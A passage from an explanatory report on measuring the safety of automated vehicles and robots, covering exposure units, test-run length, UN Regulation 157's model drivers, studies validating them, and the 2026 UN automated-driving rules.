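and count $x$ as inside the domain if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. If a new condition is one standard deviation of the bell from one recording and two from another, the two values are 0.61 and 0.14, and $\alpha(x)$ is 0.66. They set the threshold with recordings held back for this purpose, so that it wrongly excludes only a small, documented share of valid conditions. If a condition known to be outside the domain gets too high a value, their program narrows the bell that contributes most and repeats this until the value is low enough.

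Christensen and colleagues' program first merges nearly identical recordings, so a condition that occurred 10,000 times shapes the domain no more than one that occurred once. This suits a boundary, but the evaluator still needs frequencies for the scenario distribution. She could start from the counts, which they keep in a separate record. A condition inside the boundary resembles the recorded ones, but that doesn't show that the system handles it safely.

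### Per encounter, per hour or per mile

The braking car hits the pedestrian in 0.135% of encounters. Over $m$ independent encounters, its chance of at least one contact is

$$1-(1-0.00135)^m ,$$

which is 1.3% for 10 encounters, 12.6% for 100 and 74% for 1,000. A company could truthfully report either 0.135% or 74% for the same car.

The 74% depends on the encounters being independent. At the opposite extreme, the car always fails in 0.135% of neighbourhoods and never elsewhere. If it spends all 1,000 encounters in one randomly chosen neighbourhood, it has a 0.135% chance of 1,000 contacts and otherwise has none. The expected number of contacts is 1.35 in both cases, so that number is safer to report when the evaluator doesn't know how failures cluster.

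Rates per hour or per mile also depend on how often the car meets pedestrians. Suppose it meets 20 an hour in a city centre, where it averages 10 mph, and 2 an hour in a suburb, where it averages 30 mph. If it handles each encounter equally well in both places, its contact rate in the centre is ten times higher per hour and thirty times higher per mile. Comparing a fleet with human drivers in the same cities, as Waymo does, removes some of this difference.

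Which of two systems looks safer can depend on the unit of exposure. Robot A moves at 1 m/s and touches somebody once in 1,000 hours. Robot B moves at 2 m/s and touches somebody once in 800 hours. Robot A is safer per hour but less safe per kilometre, because it has a contact every 3,600 km and robot B has one every 5,760 km. If both robots patrol a corridor all day, the hourly rate describes the risk to people there. If a hospital needs a fixed number of deliveries, the rate per kilometre is more relevant, because robot A spends twice as long in the corridor to make them.

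ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise even when nothing in a vehicle has malfunctioned, uses distance in an example that Betschinske and colleagues work through. In the example, an emergency-braking system sometimes brakes for no reason. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance $B$ between collisions. The system may not brake needlessly more than once in that distance. To show this with 95% confidence under the standard's Poisson model, the developer needs about $3B$ of driving without needless braking, much the same as under the zero-failure rule. If vehicles drove 600 billion km in a year and had 300,000 rear-end collisions (invented figures), $B$ would be 2 million km and the test would be 6 million km.

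The model assumes that the expected number of events is proportional to distance, which is reasonable only if the test roads resemble the roads where the system will be used. Six million kilometres on empty motorways would contain few of the situations that make a system brake needlessly. Betschinske and colleagues found that the same calculation gives test distances that are infeasible to drive for higher levels of automation. They reviewed ways to reduce the distance and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

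### Longer runs

A longer run gives the same system more chances to fail. Suppose the corridor robot comes too close to somebody once in five hours on average, at random times. Its chance of failing in a run of $T$ hours is $1-e^{-T/5}$:

| Length of run | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.33% |
| 10 minutes | 3.3% |
| 1 hour | 18% |
| 8-hour shift | 80% |

With a tolerance of 1% per run, the robot is acceptable only if a run lasts three minutes or less.

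Cutting a long test into short runs doesn't add evidence. To certify a failure probability of at most 1% per eight-hour shift at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 299 shifts without a failure, or 2,392 hours. If she divides those hours into one-minute runs, she can certify a failure probability of at most 0.0021% per minute, which is still 1% per shift. But if she makes only 299 one-minute runs, she has five hours of evidence and can certify only 1% per minute. A robot with that failure rate would fail in 99% of shifts, so a reader who mistakes the certified number for a per-shift figure would greatly underestimate the risk.

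These conversions require a constant failure rate, but the rate can change during a run. A simulated robot often starts with no error in its position estimate. If that error grows over time, a 60-second run ends before it matters, and the rate from short runs is too low for a whole shift. If the most dangerous moment is leaving the charging station, short runs that start there give too high a rate. An evaluator can avoid both errors by testing runs as long as those in use, or by starting short runs from states sampled at random from long ones.

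### Collisions that a careful driver could not have prevented

Some specifications excuse failures that no reasonable driver could have avoided. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a system takes over the driving for part of a trip. It forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" (quoted in de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024, *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*). The regulation describes model drivers to help decide which collisions were preventable. An evaluator simulates the same traffic situation once with the system and once with a model driver. If both collide, she can treat the collision as unpreventable.

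The unsafe event is then a collision that the model driver would have avoided. This rule excuses collisions by comparing the system with a driver's skill, whereas the fault rules in an earlier section excused them by the geometry of the impact. Suppose a system collides in 12 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins, in which another car moves into its lane at a short distance. If the model driver also collides in 10 of those 12, two collisions count and the failure rate is 0.2%. If a better model driver collides in only 4 of the 12, eight collisions count and the same system's failure rate is 0.8%.

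### A cut-in, step by step

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, describe the "competent and careful" model driver, which brakes but never steers. It starts to perceive a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. It then brakes only if the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds, and its deceleration reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

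Suppose the test car drives at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s, so the gap between them shrinks by 10 m each second until the model brakes:

| Stage | Duration | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Deceleration building up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds are equal | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |

To avoid a collision, the model driver needs a gap of about 21 m when it starts to perceive the cut-in. If the gap is 25 m, the model avoids the collision, so a system that collides fails the regulation's test. If the gap is 18 m, the model hits the other car at a relative speed of about 6.7 m/s, so a system that also collides does not fail.

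The result is sensitive to the reaction time. A model that braked half a second earlier would need only 16 m, so collisions that began with a gap between 16 and 21 m would count as failures instead of being excused.

### How competent and careful are the model drivers?

Olleja and colleagues tested the regulation's two model drivers on 38 real near-crashes. The near-crashes came from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers while driving for up to three years. In each case, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from video, radar and speed data. They then removed the volunteer's braking, kept the car at constant speed from that moment, and let each model driver take over. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

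| | "Competent and careful" model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked later than the person | 27 | 10 |
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 | 28 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The "competent and careful" model crashed in three situations where ordinary drivers didn't. In all three, another car moved sideways relatively fast, and the model doesn't take sideways speed into account. Its braking delay is 1.15 seconds whether the other car moves sideways at 0.5 m/s or 1.5 m/s. With 3.5 m lanes and 1.8 m wide cars, the slower car is 0.1 m over the line when the model begins to brake, and the faster one is 1.25 m over.

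The second model uses fuzzy logic, which replaces fixed limits with degrees of danger, so it can brake gently at first. It was often far more cautious than the volunteers. In five situations it braked more than two seconds before they did, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues point out that such a model can also distort the test. It may slow down for a small sideways movement that a careful person would ignore, and so avoid a later cut-in that the person could not, in which case the regulation would require more than human skill.

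The sample favours the volunteers, since it contains only situations in which they avoided a crash. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because only three of the 685 events in the researchers' original search were crashes. The researchers also left out distracted drivers and drivers who steered away. But two thirds of the drivers were younger than 35, and less experienced drivers tend to notice hazards later. The model's three crashes in 24 dangerous situations are compatible with a true crash rate from about 3% to 32%. The evidence that the model brakes late is stronger, since it did so in 79% of the situations in which it braked.

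De Gelder and Op den Camp's simulations indicate how much the choice of driver model matters. They took traffic situations from drone recordings of German motorways and simulated each with ten starting distances, from 2 to 0.2 seconds behind the other car. When the car in front braked, the "competent and careful" model collided in 1,303 of 4,820 simulations and the fuzzy model in 15. An authority that excused every collision the model driver also had would excuse up to 27% of these simulations with the first model and 0.3% with the second. The first model collides more often because it doesn't account for the deceleration of the car in front and brakes too late. Many of the starting distances were also much shorter than a careful driver would keep, so these rates don't represent real traffic.

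### What a simplified scenario leaves out

De Gelder and Op den Camp mainly study how evaluators describe scenarios. Regulation 157 reduces each scenario to a few numbers. For a cut-in, these include the two cars' speeds and the speed of the sideways movement, all constant throughout the scenario. Evaluators can then vary the numbers and estimate how often each combination occurs, but this simplification can change the verdict.

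To measure this, they simulated 362 recorded cut-ins, 819 cut-outs (in which the car in front changes lane and reveals a slower one) and 482 cases in which the car ahead braked. They then repeated the simulations with simplified versions of these events and compared the pass/fail results. They used four driver models and three definitions of failure: a collision, a time to collision of one second or less, and a criterion based on how hard the car would have to brake.

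For cut-ins, agreement improved when the simplified version included the other car's average acceleration. It usually became much worse when the lane change was instant, because the test car had less time to react and failed in situations that were safe in the recording. When the car ahead braked, the regulation's description mostly erred in the more dangerous direction, with many simulations that failed with the recorded movements passing with the simplified ones.

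In an invented example, a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for one second and then at 1 m/s² for three seconds. The simplified version has the same start and end speeds but a steady deceleration of 2.25 m/s². After four seconds, the real car has travelled 94.5 m and the simplified one 102 m, so the car behind has 7.5 m more room in the simplified test.

The researchers summarise agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of real failures that the simplified test reproduces with the share of its failures that are real. A high score can mean little when nearly every simulation ends in failure. One of their driver models scored perfectly in two of the braking tests, but it had failed in 4,819 of 4,820 simulations, so almost any simplified test would have agreed. The overall failure rate can also hide disagreement. If a simplified test misses 20 real failures and adds 20 false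 ones, the rate is unchanged although 40 verdicts are wrong.

De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the chosen description. They also suggest replaying some recorded scenarios unchanged to check whether the description still suits the system being tested.

### The UN rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving in general. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries voted on identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada are not party to it and voted under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this mutual recognition.

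The rules were not yet in force in early October 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement that the draft, provisionally numbered 185, will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The six-month period fits the forum's expectation of January 2027 better than the one month given in WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

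Regulation 157 continues alongside the new rules. A Council of the EU document lists it among the regulations proposed for amendment at the June session. According to WAM, the roughly 90 amendments adopted there clarify existing regulations so that they still apply to automated vehicles. The two driver models described above come from the regulation's 2023 text.

WAM reports that the new rules also refer to a human driver, requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent driver's performance and pose no unreasonable risk. Sidley calls the draft's performance requirements general and qualitative. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers have to support their claims with a safety case, a documented argument based on simulation, track tests and road tests. An evaluator therefore still can't count failures until someone defines "competent" in terms of a signal, a threshold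 and a scenario distribution.

In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom submitted a list of inconsistencies in the new regulation. The list includes requirements that have no specific assessment and assessments that correspond to no requirement.

### Should a company or an authority set the specification?

The company that deploys a system usually knows more about its use than an authority does. It knows whether its robot will work in a hospital corridor or a warehouse, how long a shift lasts and how often the floor is wet. An authority that wrote one scenario distribution for all robots would get most of these details wrong. Regulation 157's model drivers cover three types of motorway scenario, and a company whose cars face other hazards needs tests for those too.

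But the company also gains from a favourable number, and it can get one without falsifying anything. It could test the first car in a dry month and report 0.1%, or test the corridor robot in one-minute runs and report 0.33%. Standards don't always prevent this. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 lets developers choose among several principles for deciding how much risk is acceptable, such as making the risk as low as reasonably possible or being at least as good as existing systems. Two companies can therefore follow the standard and set different limits.

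When an authority sets the test specification, results are comparable and the party being tested can't choose the specification itself. Comparability matters most where countries accept one another's approvals, because a car that passes a lenient test in one country can then be driven in all of them. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research at the University of Warwick, says in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that uniform requirements will help prevent the fragmented approaches that have confused developers and given them extra work.

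The drawback is that an authority's mistakes apply to everyone. A model driver who brakes half a second too late would give one product an undeserved pass if a company chose it, but every manufacturer could rely on it if it were in a regulation. Developers may also tune their systems to a public list of scenarios. An authority can counter this by publishing the scenario distribution but drawing the test scenarios only after the developer has submitted the software.

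The authority and the company can share the task. In Levy and Perl's proposal, the authority already sets the tolerance. It could also set the unsafe event, the unit of exposure and the reference driver, since these too express how much risk the public accepts. The company would supply the operational design domain and the expected mix of scenarios, along with the recordings that support them. The authority could check that mix later, because the new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform in use. If a certificate assumed 10% wet roads and the fleet's records show 40%, anyone can recalculate the number using separate limits for wet and dry roads.
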